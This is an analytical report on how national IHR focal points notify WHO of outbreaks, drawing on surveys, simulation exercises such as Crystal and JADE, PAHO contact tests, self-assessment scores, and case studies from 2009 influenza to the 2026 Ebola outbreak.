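Focal points had reported these fears before 2019. When Anema and colleagues asked what worried them about contacting WHO early, 28% feared unnecessary media attention, 25% feared causing needless alarm in their own government, 23% feared causing it within WHO, and 18% feared needless restrictions on trade or travel. Forty-two percent had none of the listed worries. When asked about contacting a neighbouring country's focal point, they most often feared alarming that country's government (31%).

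These answers are particularly relevant to informal consultation under Article 8. An official who expects that calling WHO will cause alarm at home may wait for more laboratory results, and the country then loses the days when WHO's advice would have been most useful.

### Events that never reach the focal point

A focal point can only describe delays in messages it knows about. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (Talwar, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from lower in the reporting chain. It reports a survey of 56 field epidemiologists, the officials who investigate outbreaks on the ground, and interviews with 16 of them. They worked in 19 countries and territories, often for a local or provincial health office. The researchers recruited them through training programmes between November 2023 and August 2024.

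Half of the epidemiologists said that staff shortages had a high impact on outbreak reporting, the largest share for any obstacle. The share was 43% for fear of punishment or blame, about 41% for fear of media exposure, 39% for pressure not to report, and 36% each for fear of economic damage and lack of authority.

In the interviews, one epidemiologist described a cholera outbreak in a municipality that depended on tourism and did not want to declare it. Another described an outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease, in a province where it was unusual. The hospital reported it to the provincial authorities, who apparently stopped the report from going further because the head of the hospital could have got into trouble. The same interviewee said that doctors sometimes get around such obstruction by contacting someone they know in the national ministry.

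In both cases local officials had an interest in keeping the news to themselves, so the national focal point might have had nothing to report. A law that let it write to WHO without anyone's permission would not have helped.

The study had only 56 respondents, who volunteered from a pool that probably runs into the thousands, and half of the 56 worked in India, Bangladesh or Cambodia. It is good evidence that local officials suppress reports for economic and personal reasons, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do so. Most of the few respondents working in rich countries said economic fears had no impact.

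### Refusals are rare, but nobody can tell how late the reports are

Packer and colleagues also asked whether a focal point had ever decided not to notify WHO of an event that might be an international emergency. Only 5%, or about six offices, said yes. One explained that the outbreak was local and had no risk of spreading abroad, so its decision may have been correct. Others said that staff had applied Annex 2 late, that the infected people had already gone home to another country, or that notifying was someone else's responsibility. Only one of the quoted reasons, "maybe fear of its impact", is openly about consequences.

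Wilson and colleagues reported finding no evidence of intentional non-compliance. That fairly describes what people told them, but the 5% is best read as a minimum, because an official questionnaire is a poor way to discover deliberate concealment and its wording would miss many cases. If the tourism ministry delays a draft for a week, for example, the focal point has not decided anything, and its staff can honestly answer no. On WHO's podcast, Halabi distinguished between governments that are unable to report and those that are unwilling, and quoted one focal point as saying that "all public health emergencies are political".

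The answers about speed are even harder to interpret. Most respondents (69%) said they usually notify WHO within 24 to 48 hours of determining that an event is notifiable, and 28% said they take 48 to 72 hours. Article 6 allows 24 hours, so the answers, read literally, mean that 97% of focal points usually miss the deadline.

This is probably too harsh. An office that usually notifies within a day may have chosen "24 to 48 hours" as the nearest answer. The Article 6 time limit also runs from the state's assessment of the event, whereas the survey measured from when someone determined that the event was notifiable, and clearance can separate the two. Suppose epidemiologists conclude at 09:00 on Monday that an outbreak is notifiable. A senior official approves the message at 15:00 on Tuesday, and the focal point sends it at 17:00. By the survey's measure, the notification took 32 hours, but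 a government that treats the official's approval as the last step of its assessment would say it took two.

Some respondents may instead have counted from the day the first report reached the ministry. Since the IHR allow 48 hours for assessment before the 24-hour deadline starts, a notification 72 hours after that report would still be on time. The same answers could therefore come from offices that almost always report late or from offices that almost always report on time.

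Focal points' own records may not contain the dates needed to work out how quickly they report events. Talwar and Kirk (2026), in *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, examined ten years of entries in the Australian focal point's incident system, covering 967 reported events. They could see when the focal point learned of each event, but not which events it passed on to WHO or why. The system also did not reliably record when an event began or when officials detected it. If a rich country with a dedicated incident centre cannot reconstruct its own reporting times, estimates from busier and poorer offices deserve little confidence.

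Some delays may be much longer. An epidemiologist interviewed by Talwar and colleagues described confirming and responding to an outbreak before writing to WHO after a week or two. They suggest that some governments prefer to wait until they can say an outbreak is under control, perhaps to avoid restrictions on trade or travel. The epidemiologist worked at provincial level, so the account is weak evidence about national practice. But waiting would make sense for a government that fears restrictions, and the survey's answers about a "usual" notification would not reveal it.

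### What the researchers recommended

Wilson and colleagues put better training and guidance first, because WHO could provide them fairly quickly. They wanted WHO to update its 2006 guide for focal points, translate it into more languages and make its online courses easier to find and use. Half of the respondents said their focal point had no plan for ongoing staff training. On the podcast, Wilson and Halabi also proposed mandatory training modules and a rapid course for people who have to take over at short notice.

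Much of this training seems aimed at the people who need it least, since focal point staff already know the rules fairly well and a better course would not give them authority over another ministry. Training the officials who approve notifications is more promising, because a finance official who already knows about the 24-hour deadline is less likely to delay. Interviewees in health ministries told the researchers that WHO's training was good but designed for people like themselves, and that finance and environment ministries should receive it too. WHO's summary of the study accordingly recommends identifying the decision-makers in every sector with IHR responsibilities and training them together.

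The researchers also recommended more contact between focal points. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said they sometimes or often communicated directly with their counterparts abroad, and 85% found WHO's regional workshops very or somewhat useful, the highest rating for any WHO resource. A small island state can learn more from a neighbour that also has a two-person office than from a general manual. Halabi suggested a group chat for the world's focal points, something like a Slack channel, but acknowledged that some governments would hesitate to be that open.

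Wilson and colleagues had less to offer on the problems of authority and politics. They suggested that over the longer term WHO collect examples of how focal points work without legal power over other ministries, speed up approval, and deal with competing political and economic interests. The examples could include national laws and written agreements between ministries. WHO would have to be careful, since each state decides how to organise its own government. According to Resolve to Save Lives, the 2024 amendments introduced the National IHR Authority in response to problems that the survey had helped document.

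None of these measures would compensate a country that loses tourists because it reported honestly. Halabi proposed on WHO's podcast that governments commit internationally to protect such countries from the financial consequences, but did not know whether this was politically feasible.

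## Do focal points answer when WHO tests them?

Most focal points answer WHO's emails during a test, but many don't answer the telephone. The longest record of these tests comes from Exercise Crystal, a simulated health emergency that WHO's Western Pacific office has run almost every year since 2008. The office held none in 2009, when WHO was already in frequent contact with focal points about the influenza pandemic. Goddard and colleagues, who work in that office, analysed the 16 exercises held up to 2024.

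The 2019 survey relied only on offices' own accounts of how they behave. In the Crystal exercise, WHO can observe their behaviour directly, but everyone involved knows the emergency is simulated.

### How Exercise Crystal works

WHO sends the participating offices a series of messages about an invented event, and staff respond as the messages arrive. Eleven of the 16 scenarios concerned respiratory viruses. Until 2015 WHO usually invited the region's 27 States Parties. Since 2016 it has invited all 37 countries and areas it works with there, 22 of them in the Pacific islands. The areas are territories such as New Caledonia, which can have their own contact points.

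Goddard and colleagues tracked six measures. Each yearly percentage is a share of the offices that took part, and the means below are averages of those percentages.

| Measure | What counts as success | Mean, 2008–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Email | WHO reaches the office by email | 99% |
| Telephone | WHO reaches the office by telephone | 64% |
| Conference call | The office joins a telephone or video conference at the start or end | 73% |
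| Notification | The office emails the WHO contact point to notify the event | 80% |
| Website text | The office emails WHO information for a post on the Event Information Site, WHO's restricted website | 77% |
| Other sectors | The office contacts another agency, or an organiser who plays one | 73% |

Some of these definitions are lenient. An office whose registered telephone number does not work still passes if WHO reaches it on another number it has supplied. The 64% may therefore overstate how often a caller with only the official directory would get through. The measure for other sectors may be too low, because organisers could see only emails and would have missed a telephone call to the agriculture ministry, for example.

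None of the six measures records how long an office took, so Crystal can't show whether offices would meet the IHR's 24-hour deadlines.

### The yearly results

Every participant has answered email in every exercise since 2012. The other measures vary much more, as the results since 2016 show:

| Year | Scenario | Participants | Telephone | Notified | Website text | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
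| 2016 | New coronavirus | 28 | 29% | 79% | 75% | 64% |
| 2017 | New influenza in cats and people | 30 | 87% | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 2018 | Deliberate release of tularaemia bacteria | 30 | 83% | 87% | 80% | 53% |
| 2019 | New influenza | 14 | No data | 100% | 100% | No data |
| 2020 | Possible vaccine side effects | 27 | 74% | 93% | 78% | 74% |
| 2021 | New influenza | 27 | 63% | 78% | 70% | 81% |
| 2022 | New influenza | 24 | 50% | 96% | 100% | 88% |
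| 2023 | Radiological event | 33 | 61% | 91% | 42% | 52% |
| 2024 | Oropouche, an insect-borne virus | 35 | 60% | 57% | 89% | 66% |

Telephone results have hardly improved since the first exercise. WHO reached 57% of participants by telephone in 2008 and 60% (21 of 35) in 2024. Some years in between were better, but the rise from 29% in 2016 to 87% in 2017 is too large to reflect a real change in how offices were run. It probably has more to do with how WHO made or counted the calls, and Goddard and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring methods changed over time.

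Offices do worst by telephone, and their low rate there matters most at night, when a call can wake a duty officer and an email usually can't.

Goddard and colleagues conclude that notification has improved. The share of participants that notified the event rose from 28% in 2011 to 57% in 2024, but the 2024 result is the lowest since 2011. Only 20 of the 35 offices notified the Oropouche outbreak, although 31 sent WHO text about it for the restricted website, so at least 11 gave WHO information about the outbreak without formally notifying it. Some may have judged that the event didn't require notification, and others may have thought the website text was enough. WHO would still have heard from most of the offices in a real outbreak, so the 57% rate makes their performance look worse than it was.

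### An accident outside the usual field

In the 2023 radiological scenario, 30 of 33 offices notified WHO, but only 14 supplied text for the website and 17 contacted another sector, the lowest rates on record for both tasks. An office can notify WHO with one email, but describing a radiation accident for other governments requires information that a health ministry seldom has, and staff may not know whom to ask. Goddard and colleagues cite the drop in website text as a reason to train offices for all hazards.

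The results for other sectors fit this explanation fairly well. Apart from a small food safety exercise in 2014, in which all ten participants contacted another agency, the contact rate was highest in the influenza scenarios, at 80% to 88%. Focal points have dealt with agriculture ministries over bird flu for years. The rate was almost as low for the deliberate release scenario in 2018 as for the radiological event. The natural partners in those two cases would be the police or a nuclear regulator.

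Governments in the Americas also rate themselves poorly on radiation. PAHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2024) reports that the scores they gave themselves for 2023 averaged 79% for surveillance and about 51% for radiation emergencies.

Still, this is one radiological exercise with 33 offices. Nine more offices took part than in 2022, and the newcomers may have been weaker. They can't account for the whole drop, because even if nine offices had all failed to supply text, 58% of the other 24 would have supplied it, against 100% the year before. The instructions may also have been less clear, or the scenario harder. Contact with other sectors was also fairly low (64%) in the 2016 coronavirus scenario, even though a coronavirus is well within a health ministry's field.

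WHO could test the explanation by running a second radiological scenario with the same offices. Its European office used a radiation accident in *Exercise JADE 2023* (2024) and a chemical event two years later.

### The offices that stay away

All the percentages so far leave out offices that didn't take part. This makes a large difference for a year of low turnout but little for 2024, when the 21 offices that answered the telephone were 60% of the 35 participants and 57% of all 37 countries and areas.

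An absent office may still have been reachable, so the true share could be higher or lower than the published one. The lowest figure below assumes that every absent office would have failed, and the highest assumes that all of them would have succeeded.

| Exercise and measure | Participants that succeeded | Lowest share of all 37 | Highest share of all 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, telephone | 21 of 35 (60%) | 57% | 62% |
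| 2022, telephone | 12 of 24 (50%) | 32% | 68% |
| 2022, notification | 23 of 24 (96%) | 62% | 97% |
| 2019, notification | 14 of 14 (100%) | 38% | 100% |

The perfect score in 2019 is the least informative number in the record because it leaves out most of the region's Pacific islands. WHO's list of the 14 participants includes Australia, China, Japan and Singapore, but only one of the region's 22 Pacific island countries and areas, New Caledonia. The other 21 are mostly small places, where a focal point may have few staff.

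At least five countries missed the 2019 exercise because they were dealing with measles outbreaks. That is a good reason to skip a simulation, but it also leaves overstretched offices out of the results. In a real emergency, WHO might need an answer from an office already managing another outbreak.

Across the 15 exercises with telephone results, WHO issued 469 invitations and reached focal points by telephone 243 times, or 52%, compared with the published mean of 64%.

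### Europe's exercise found dead numbers

WHO's European office modelled its exercise, JADE (Joint Assessment and Detection of Events), on Crystal. WHO/Europe's *Exercise JADE 2019* (2020) describes the second JADE, held in November 2019. The office invited 55 states and 46 took part, each for five hours on one of three days. In the scenario, a new virus spread from cats to people and then from person to person.

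The report says that all 46 participants concluded they had to notify WHO. That count may be slightly too high, since it also mentions one office that accepted the invitation but never responded, and three that dropped out wholly or partly during the exercise. But the result agrees with the earlier evidence that focal points recognise a notifiable event when someone describes it to them.

Focal points had more trouble sending the notification. In 29% of cases it arrived without the state's risk assessment, and they often failed to send it to the WHO contact point. The organisers then gave them the right address and prompted them for the missing assessment. This help makes sense in a training exercise, but it means JADE can't show how many notifications would have arrived complete and in the right place without it.

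WHO/Europe also asked the offices for an alternative to formal notification, and most didn't immediately think of informal consultation under Article 8. They did better when WHO gave them a draft website post with deliberate errors to correct. Most fixed all or nearly all of the errors.

The most useful findings came before the exercise started. When some offices didn't reply to WHO's emails, staff called their official numbers. Many of the email addresses and numbers no longer worked, and many of the working numbers led to the switchboard of a large organisation. Five offices couldn't log in to the Event Information Site. Six offices updated their contact details because of the exercise.

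After the first JADE exercise in 2018, WHO recommended that focal points replace officials' individual email addresses with shared ones. A year later, none of the states taking part for a second time had done so. One changed its address after the 2019 exercise. It seems more likely that nobody in those governments thought this was their job than that they lacked the money, since a shared mailbox costs almost nothing.

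JADE ran entirely by email, so it produced no telephone rate to compare with Crystal's. Participants suggested including real phone calls in future, but WHO/Europe's *Joint Assessment and Detection of Events (JADE)* (2025) describes an exercise that still consisted of emails.

### The Americas answer the telephone more often

PAHO runs a simpler test that checks only whether it can reach each of its region's 35 focal points. It has done so every year since 2007 and twice a year since 2012.

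In December 2024, PAHO reached 32 of the 35 focal points by both email and telephone, and the other three by one of the two, according to PAHO (2025). Twenty-four offices answered the email within an hour. Three took more than a day, and one of those took more than 36 hours. PAHO's template manual sets a two-hour target for duty officers to answer such a test, which at least three offices missed. Taking more than a day to answer a real verification request would also break the IHR's 24-hour deadline.

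Results were worse during the COVID-19 pandemic. PAHO reached 33 offices by telephone in 2019 (PAHO, 2020). It reached 28 by both channels at least once in 2020 (PAHO, 2021) and 23 in 2021, according to a second PAHO (2021) report published three months later. The year wasn't over, so PAHO may have reached more offices later. Only 25 of the 35 offices had confirmed or updated their contact details by early August 2021, when WHO had just moved the process to a new online platform. Outdated contact details and exhausted staff may each explain part of the fall.

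The recovery took several years. PAHO reached 29 offices by both channels in late 2022 (PAHO, 2023) and 29 again in December 2023 (PAHO, 2024). In June 2024 it reached 33, or 94%.

It isn't clear why telephone contact works so much better in the Americas than in the Western Pacific, where only 60% of participants answered in 2024. The Caribbean also has many small island states, so small size doesn't fully explain the gap. PAHO tests twice as often, and it sends each state's result to the government and to PAHO's own office in the country, which can follow up on a number that doesn't work. PAHO credits those country offices with getting all 35 states to confirm their contact details in 2023. PAHO's test also requires only a reply, while an office taking part in Crystal has to deal with an invented outbreak at the same time.

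Newer exercises have added less measured evidence. WHO reports that Indonesia and 30 other countries and areas took part in Crystal on 3 December 2025. In July 2025, WHO's South-East Asia office ran the third round of its own exercise, SAPHIRE, on a food safety event, with more than 190 participants. According to WHO, participants reported clearer procedures and better access to the Event Information Site. These reports are encouraging but are weaker evidence than a count of answered calls. WHO also planned to analyse response times and to give a confidential country report to each focal point that requested one.

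### How governments score themselves

Every state must also grade itself each year on how well it can carry out the IHR. For each indicator, it picks one of five levels, which becomes a percentage. In an example from the US National Academies, level 3 gives a score of 3 ÷ 5 = 60%.

The score that covers focal points combines three indicators listed in WHO's *SPAR Scores*: the focal point's functions, coordination between sectors, and advocacy for the IHR. A country with an excellent duty rota but no coordination between ministries could get the same score as one with excellent coordination but no duty rota.

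In the Americas these scores averaged about 66% for 2023. That December, PAHO reached 83% of the region's focal points by both channels, and six months later it reached 94%. The figures are compatible because a self-score is not a response rate. A focal point can answer every call and still have no power to get information from other ministries.

The two measures can differ widely, as they do for Guyana. It scored 20% for 2023, which is possible only if it chose the lowest level on all three indicators. Yet PAHO reached every state in the region, including Guyana, by email or telephone in December 2024. At a regional meeting in 2017, Guyana's coordinator described written procedures, a duty roster and three senior officials whom callers could reach by mobile phone. The coordinator also said that the country lacked a legal or administrative basis for staying reachable at all hours, according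 to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005) National Focal Points Regional Meeting* (2018).

Guyana's scores fell in 13 of 15 areas between 2022 and 2023. A stricter official filling in the form is a more likely explanation than the health system getting worse in nearly every area within a year. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005) SPAR second edition* cautions that states interpret the questions differently.

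High self-assessed scores need the same caution. Canada and Chile each gave themselves 100%. Venezuela gave itself 53%, well above Guyana, but answered none of the three real verification requests it received in the year to mid-July 2024. PAHO reports contact test results only as regional totals, so outsiders can't check whether the governments that rate themselves highly also answer the tests.

A single country's self-score is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone will answer. It may be more useful to the government itself, as a list of things to fix, provided the same people apply the same standard each year.

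### What an exercise can't show

The biggest omission from these tests is political pressure. Notifying WHO of an invented virus doesn't drive away tourists or embarrass a minister, so nobody has a reason to withhold the notification. Even the high notification rates show only what offices do when reporting has no political or economic consequences. In the 2019 survey, many focal points said that politics and trade affected their real notifications.

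Clearance is hard to simulate for a similar reason. A finance ministry that has to approve real notifications is unlikely to spend an afternoon on a fictional outbreak among cats. JADE participants complained that five hours left them too little time to consult other institutions. WHO could make the exercise longer, but the officials who delay real notifications would still have no reason to attend.

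An exercise also begins with the focal point already informed. In JADE 2019, the organisers supplied the laboratory report and the number of deaths. In a real outbreak, the news may reach the focal point late or not at all, as Talwar and colleagues found.

Exercises that WHO announces in advance and holds during the day also don't test readiness at night. WHO/Europe sent JADE participants a test message a week beforehand and checked their video links and logins. JADE 2025 took place within a single working day, and SAPHIRE ran from 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. Indian time. Focal points that said in the 2019 survey that they had no round-the-clock cover could have passed such an exercise.

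Even a well-organised office may be much less well staffed at night. At the 2017 meeting, Canada's representative said that a watch officer handles IHR messages during office hours, with up to three colleagues and a technical adviser on hand. At other times the work passes to a rota of volunteers from across the agency, who are specially trained and paid overtime. They aren't public health specialists and have to call one if they need advice. An exercise held at 10 a.m. would test only the daytime team. An unannounced call at 3 a.m. would be a better test, and a future network of AI incident contact offices could run one cheaply.

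Finally, exercises usually take place while the telephones and the internet are working. Participants at the 2017 meeting recalled that Dominica had no communications for almost a week during that year's hurricanes. They suggested satellite phones as a backup, though these don't work everywhere either. This problem could be central in AI incidents, because an attack on computer networks might disable or compromise email, the one channel that focal points almost always answer.

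## How did focal points perform in real outbreaks?

Focal points answer real questions more slowly than they do test messages. In 2025 WHO sent governments 255 verification requests about health events and risks, and only 61% were answered within 24 hours, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*. WHO sends these requests only about events it learned of from someone other than the focal point, so we first need to know how often that happens.

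### Who told WHO first

WHO's internal event database contained 7,321 events worldwide from 2001 to 2020, and WHO confirmed 5,013 of them as real (WHO, 2022). Focal points or other parts of national governments were the first source for 34% of the confirmed events. WHO's own monitoring and other outside sources accounted for the rest.

The early years predate focal points, so the yearly average for 2007 to 2020, 43%, is a fairer measure. Even that figure doesn't separate the focal point from the rest of the government. The regional figures for 2020 vary a lot:

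| WHO region | Confirmed events, 2020 | Government was the first source |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 89 | 17 (19%) |
| Americas | 123 | 91 (74%) |
| Europe | 93 | 76 (82%) |

The African figure partly reflects how reports are recorded. WHO's country offices there pass messages from focal points to the regional office, so the database may list WHO as the source of news that came from a government. WHO concedes that it can't accurately estimate how much African focal points contributed.

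The other two figures probably overstate how well governments usually report events, because 2020 was an unusual year. COVID-19 accounted for 61% of the confirmed events in the Americas and 67% in Europe, and the database often counted its arrival in each country as a separate event. These arrivals were easy to report because everyone was already watching for the disease.

Figures for the Americas from after the worst of the pandemic are more informative. According to PAHO, focal points were the first source for 75 of 118 events (64%) from mid-July 2023 to March 2024, and other national authorities were the first source for another 19. For 2025, PAHO counted 157 detected events, of which focal points reported 78, or about half. The two counts may use different definitions, so the drop may not be real. Both shares are far above the 19% that WHO found worldwide for 2007 and 2008, and at least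 some of that improvement is probably real.

These percentages exclude outbreaks that nobody reported. Ten of the 35 states in the Americas had no recorded events between July 2023 and March 2024. Most are small Caribbean islands, where that is plausible. But El Salvador and Nicaragua, with several million people each, also had none, while Honduras, which borders both, had 14. It seems more likely that Honduras looked harder for outbreaks, or that its neighbours reported fewer of theirs, than that Honduras simply had more.

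The database also contains little besides disease. Infections made up 80% of the confirmed events from 2001 to 2020, and chemical hazards about 1%. Chemical accidents with international consequences may be rare, but the low chemical share is also consistent with evidence that many focal points receive little information from outside the health sector.

### How fast states answer WHO's questions

Between July 2023 and March 2024, PAHO's software and staff screened about 1.64 million articles and picked out 1,590 items for a closer look. Only 22 of these led to a verification request. Governments answered 19 of the requests, and the three sent to Venezuela got no answer.

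WHO's regional reports give the share of requests answered within 24 hours for 2017 (*Acute Public Health Events Assessed by*, WHO, 2018), 2018 and 2019 (separate reports, both WHO, 2020), and 2020 (WHO, 2022).

| Year | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 39% | 67% |
| 2019 | 43% | 88% |
| 2020 | 62% | 88% |

The share for the Americas was 38% in 2017, so it had hardly changed in three years before it jumped in 2020. WHO thinks the urgency of COVID-19 contributed to the jump. The European figures are based on very few cases. Europe had only 17 requests in 2020, and the whole shortfall came from two late replies.

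Of the 42 requests in the Americas in 2020, focal points answered 26 within a day, eight more within two days and four later. The other four, about one in ten, received no answer. About 81% of the requests had a reply within 48 hours, which is less alarming than the 24-hour figure alone.

WHO's requests go disproportionately to places where the normal channel has already failed or where the press reported the outbreak before the ministry did, so these rates don't describe focal points in general. A government that reports its own outbreaks promptly gives WHO little reason to ask. The United States, for example, had seven recorded events in PAHO's 2023–2024 period and received no requests.

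Even so, the global result for 2025 is poor, because a focal point can meet the deadline just by acknowledging the request. About 100 requests apparently did not get even an acknowledgement in time, unless WHO counts only substantive replies.

Ramakrishnan complains that WHO's annual report doesn't explain the delays or say whether the remaining requests were ever answered. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked for the same information at the World Health Assembly in May 2026. Two years earlier, WHO had reported, without giving percentages, that delays in notification and verification continued in 2023. WHO (2022) could not calculate response times for Africa because staff there had entered too few of the requests in the database.

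WHO labels an event "unverifiable" when no national authority supplied information about it despite repeated efforts. WHO gave this label to 341 of the 7,321 events from 2001 to 2020, or about 5%. This is the nearest thing to a count of outright silence, though some of those governments may have had no information to give.

All of these figures start from WHO's request. PAHO also tracks the median time between the start of a confirmed event and the day PAHO first hears of it, which its results framework lists as 15 and 12 days. By the time WHO makes a request, the outbreak has usually been under way for much longer than 24 hours. To see what governments and focal points were doing in that time, we have to look at individual outbreaks.

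### Mexico and the United States, 2009

The new rules had their first serious test less than two years after they took effect. On 11 April 2009 PAHO noticed press reports of a respiratory outbreak in La Gloria, a village in the Mexican state of Veracruz, and asked Mexico's focal point about them. Mexico confirmed the outbreak the next day. The exchange of messages went exactly as the drafters had wanted.

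But Mexico couldn't tell WHO that a new influenza virus was circulating, because nobody in the country knew yet. Laboratories in North America identified the virus in Mexican patients only on 23 April, eleven days after Mexico's reply.

On 15 April the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified an unfamiliar influenza virus in a child in California, and on 17 April it found the same virus in a second child who had no known contact with the first. The United States reported the cases to WHO on 18 April. On 25 April the Director-General declared the first international health emergency under the new rules.

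A single human case of a new influenza subtype is notifiable, so the American report could be considered two days late. The delay seems understandable, because one strange result can be a laboratory error and the second case removed most of the doubt. Reporting also put American trade at risk. Several countries soon restricted imports of North American pork, although people do not catch influenza by eating it.

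The two focal points therefore performed about equally well, and the difference in what they could report came from their countries' laboratories. Both children had fallen ill in late March, so even a country with some of the best laboratories in the world took more than two weeks to identify the cause.

### Guinea, 2014

The West African Ebola epidemic probably began with a small boy in the village of Meliandou in Guinea, who fell ill in late December 2013. According to WHO's later reconstruction, the head of the village health post told district officials on 24 January 2014 that several people had died quickly after severe diarrhoea, and investigators thought the illness looked like cholera, which is common in the area. Guinea had never had a recorded Ebola outbreak, and health workers had no particular reason to suspect one.

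Local hospitals and health officials alerted Guinea's health ministry in Conakry on 10 March. On 13 March the ministry issued an alert about an unidentified disease, and WHO's African regional office opened a file on the event, which it suspected was Lassa fever. About a week later, a laboratory in Lyon, France, identified the disease as Ebola. On 23 March WHO announced that Guinea had notified it of the outbreak, with 49 cases and 29 deaths.

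More than ten weeks passed between the boy's illness and the alert to the ministry, and at most 13 days between that alert and the notification. WHO had a file open for ten of those days. A better focal point in Conakry could have saved only a little of this time.

The most criticised delay was WHO's own, after Guinea's notification. The Director-General did not declare an international health emergency until 8 August, 138 days after the notification was announced. By then the virus had been in Liberia for more than four months and in Sierra Leone for more than two.

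The governments were also partly to blame. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that treated many of the early patients, later wrote that Guinea and Sierra Leone were at first reluctant to recognise how serious the outbreak was. A government can therefore notify WHO of an outbreak on time and still play it down for months.

### Wuhan, 31 December 2019 to 12 January 2020

On 31 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission published a statement about a cluster of viral pneumonia. WHO's office in China found it on the commission's website, and a WHO system that scans the internet picked up a separate report. By then China's National Health Commission, the health ministry, had sent a team to Wuhan.

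WHO's chronology of the following days is short:

- **1 January:** WHO asks the Chinese authorities to verify the reports.
- **2 January:** WHO's representative in China repeats the request and offers help.
- **3 January:** Chinese officials reply with information on a cluster of pneumonia of unknown cause.
- **9 January:** China tells WHO that the cause is a new coronavirus.
- **11 and 12 January:** A Chinese scientist's team publishes the virus's genome, and China then officially shares genome sequences.

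The reply on 3 January missed the 24-hour deadline by about a day, but it was useful. It included a count of 44 cases, 11 of them severe, and WHO made these figures public on 5 January.

The reply's omissions were the more serious problem. At least one commercial laboratory had already found signs of a coronavirus resembling the SARS virus in a patient's sample, and doctors in Wuhan were sharing such a result on 30 December. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that a government laboratory had decoded the full genome by 2 January. Other countries needed the genome to develop a test, but they waited nine days for it. In its 5 January bulletin, WHO still described the cause as unknown.

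The contact office is hard to blame for the missing genome. On the day China replied to WHO, the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish findings about the disease without permission. Whoever drafted the reply presumably knew about this order or worked for people who did. Better communications equipment and a clearer manual would not have exempted them from it.

The bulletin also reported no infected health workers and no evidence of significant spread between people. Chinese investigators may have believed this at the time. China publicly confirmed human-to-human transmission on 20 January. Historians will probably disagree for years about how much earlier officials suspected it.

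The Chinese government denies that it delayed. A year later, Sun Yang of the National Health Commission told WHO's Executive Board that China had "immediately notified WHO" and shared the genome "at the earliest possible time", according to SABC News' *China defends early actions on COVID-19 after panel report*. Wuhan did publish its statement before WHO asked about the cluster, so the government was not hiding it altogether. But in WHO's chronology, WHO first learned of the cluster from a website and had to ask China twice before it got an answer.

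Four of these outbreaks can be compared, including SARS from the opening chronology. The dates of first illness were reconstructed later, and the intervals are approximate.

| Outbreak | First known illness until national officials knew | From then until the first official message to WHO |
|---|---|---|
| SARS, China, 2002–2003 | 12 weeks | 3 days |
| New influenza, United States, 2009 | 2.5 weeks | 3 days |
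| Ebola, Guinea, 2013–2014 | 10.5 weeks | Up to 13 days |
| COVID-19, China, 2019–2020 | 2 to 4 weeks | About 3 days, after WHO had asked |

A focal point mostly affects the last column, which measures only when a government first wrote to WHO. As with SARS, the longer wait in the other three cases came earlier, while patients were in local hospitals and the national government had not yet heard of them or did not know what disease they had. That column doesn't measure what the government reported, so China's reply about COVID-19 looks as good as the American report of 2009, although only the American report described the virus.

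### Two outbreaks in May 2026

The best recent example of prompt reporting came during the hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, when the United Kingdom's focal point notified WHO on the day a laboratory identified the virus. PHM (2026), a briefing by a network of health activists, reports that the Director-General thanked the United Kingdom at the World Health Assembly on 19 May for notifying WHO and other countries through the IHR. At that time, there were 11 cases and three deaths. WHO considered the risk of global spread low and was monitoring the quarantined passengers and crew.

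The notification came promptly after the diagnosis, though not after the first illness. It was also fairly easy to send, since British officials had little reason to worry that a report about a Dutch-flagged ship at sea would hurt tourism or trade. The American report of 2009 is better evidence that a government will report promptly even when doing so may harm its interests.

The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda looks more like Guinea in 2014. Two days after declaring an emergency, the Director-General reported more than 500 suspected cases, up from 246, and 130 suspected deaths, including deaths among health workers (Rev, *World Health Assembly in Geneva*). An outbreak of that size doesn't double in two days, so most of the increase must have come from finding cases that already existed.

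Fighting in the Congolese province of Ituri had recently displaced more than 100,000 people, making it difficult to trace patients or get samples to a laboratory. These numbers suggest that the virus had spread for some time before anyone could count the patients, but they do not show how quickly either focal point wrote to WHO once it knew about the outbreak.

Focal points also matter less once an outbreak is this serious. According to Rev's transcript, the Director-General consulted the health ministers of both countries directly before declaring the emergency. A standing contact office is most useful in the days before ministers are willing to talk directly.

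### What the Review Committees concluded

After a major outbreak, WHO usually convenes a Review Committee, a panel of outside experts who assess how well the IHR worked. Three of these panels examined the crises above, and each found fault with focal points.

The first review committee reported in 2011, after the influenza pandemic. It saw indications that focal points were "not yet a timely source of initial, early information on events" and noted that some countries seemed to set a high threshold for notification. In the pandemic, Mexico had answered within a day and the United States had reported within three, but the committee was reviewing the first years of the IHR as a whole, and other countries' records were weaker.

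A separate committee on whether to give states more time to build up their health systems then named the limited capacity and authority of focal points as a key obstacle to carrying out the rules. In 2016, the committee on Ebola also reported that many focal points lacked authority and resources.

According to a slide presentation by Carmen Dolea, who heads WHO's IHR secretariat, the committee on COVID-19 found that many focal points lacked resources, and many lacked the power or position in government to do what Article 4 requires (Dolea, in *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, summarising WHO's *Report of the Review Committee*, 2021). The committee also found that people often confuse the focal point with the authorities responsible for carrying out health measures. This confusion leads people to expect a small communications office to answer for failures in hospitals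 or at airports, and makes it harder to hold the responsible ministry to account.

The committee's wider conclusions were more critical of governments. It found that many countries had applied the IHR only in part, did not know their obligations well enough or chose to disregard some of them, according to *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), a summary by WFPHA, a federation of public health associations. The committee considered the rules basically sound. It doubted that extra levels of alert would have helped, because many governments had responded slowly to the alerts they did receive. It also found that WHO had not fully used its existing powers.

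Experts who studied three different crises over ten years reached nearly the same conclusion, that focal points need more authority. The offices' own staff say much the same, so it is probably right. But it is also a convenient conclusion for a committee that reports to WHO's member states, because it doesn't accuse any particular government of hiding an outbreak. The cases above fit it only loosely. Guinea's main problem was that nobody recognised Ebola, and more authority for the focal point would not have changed that. In Wuhan, the people with authority appear to have held information back.

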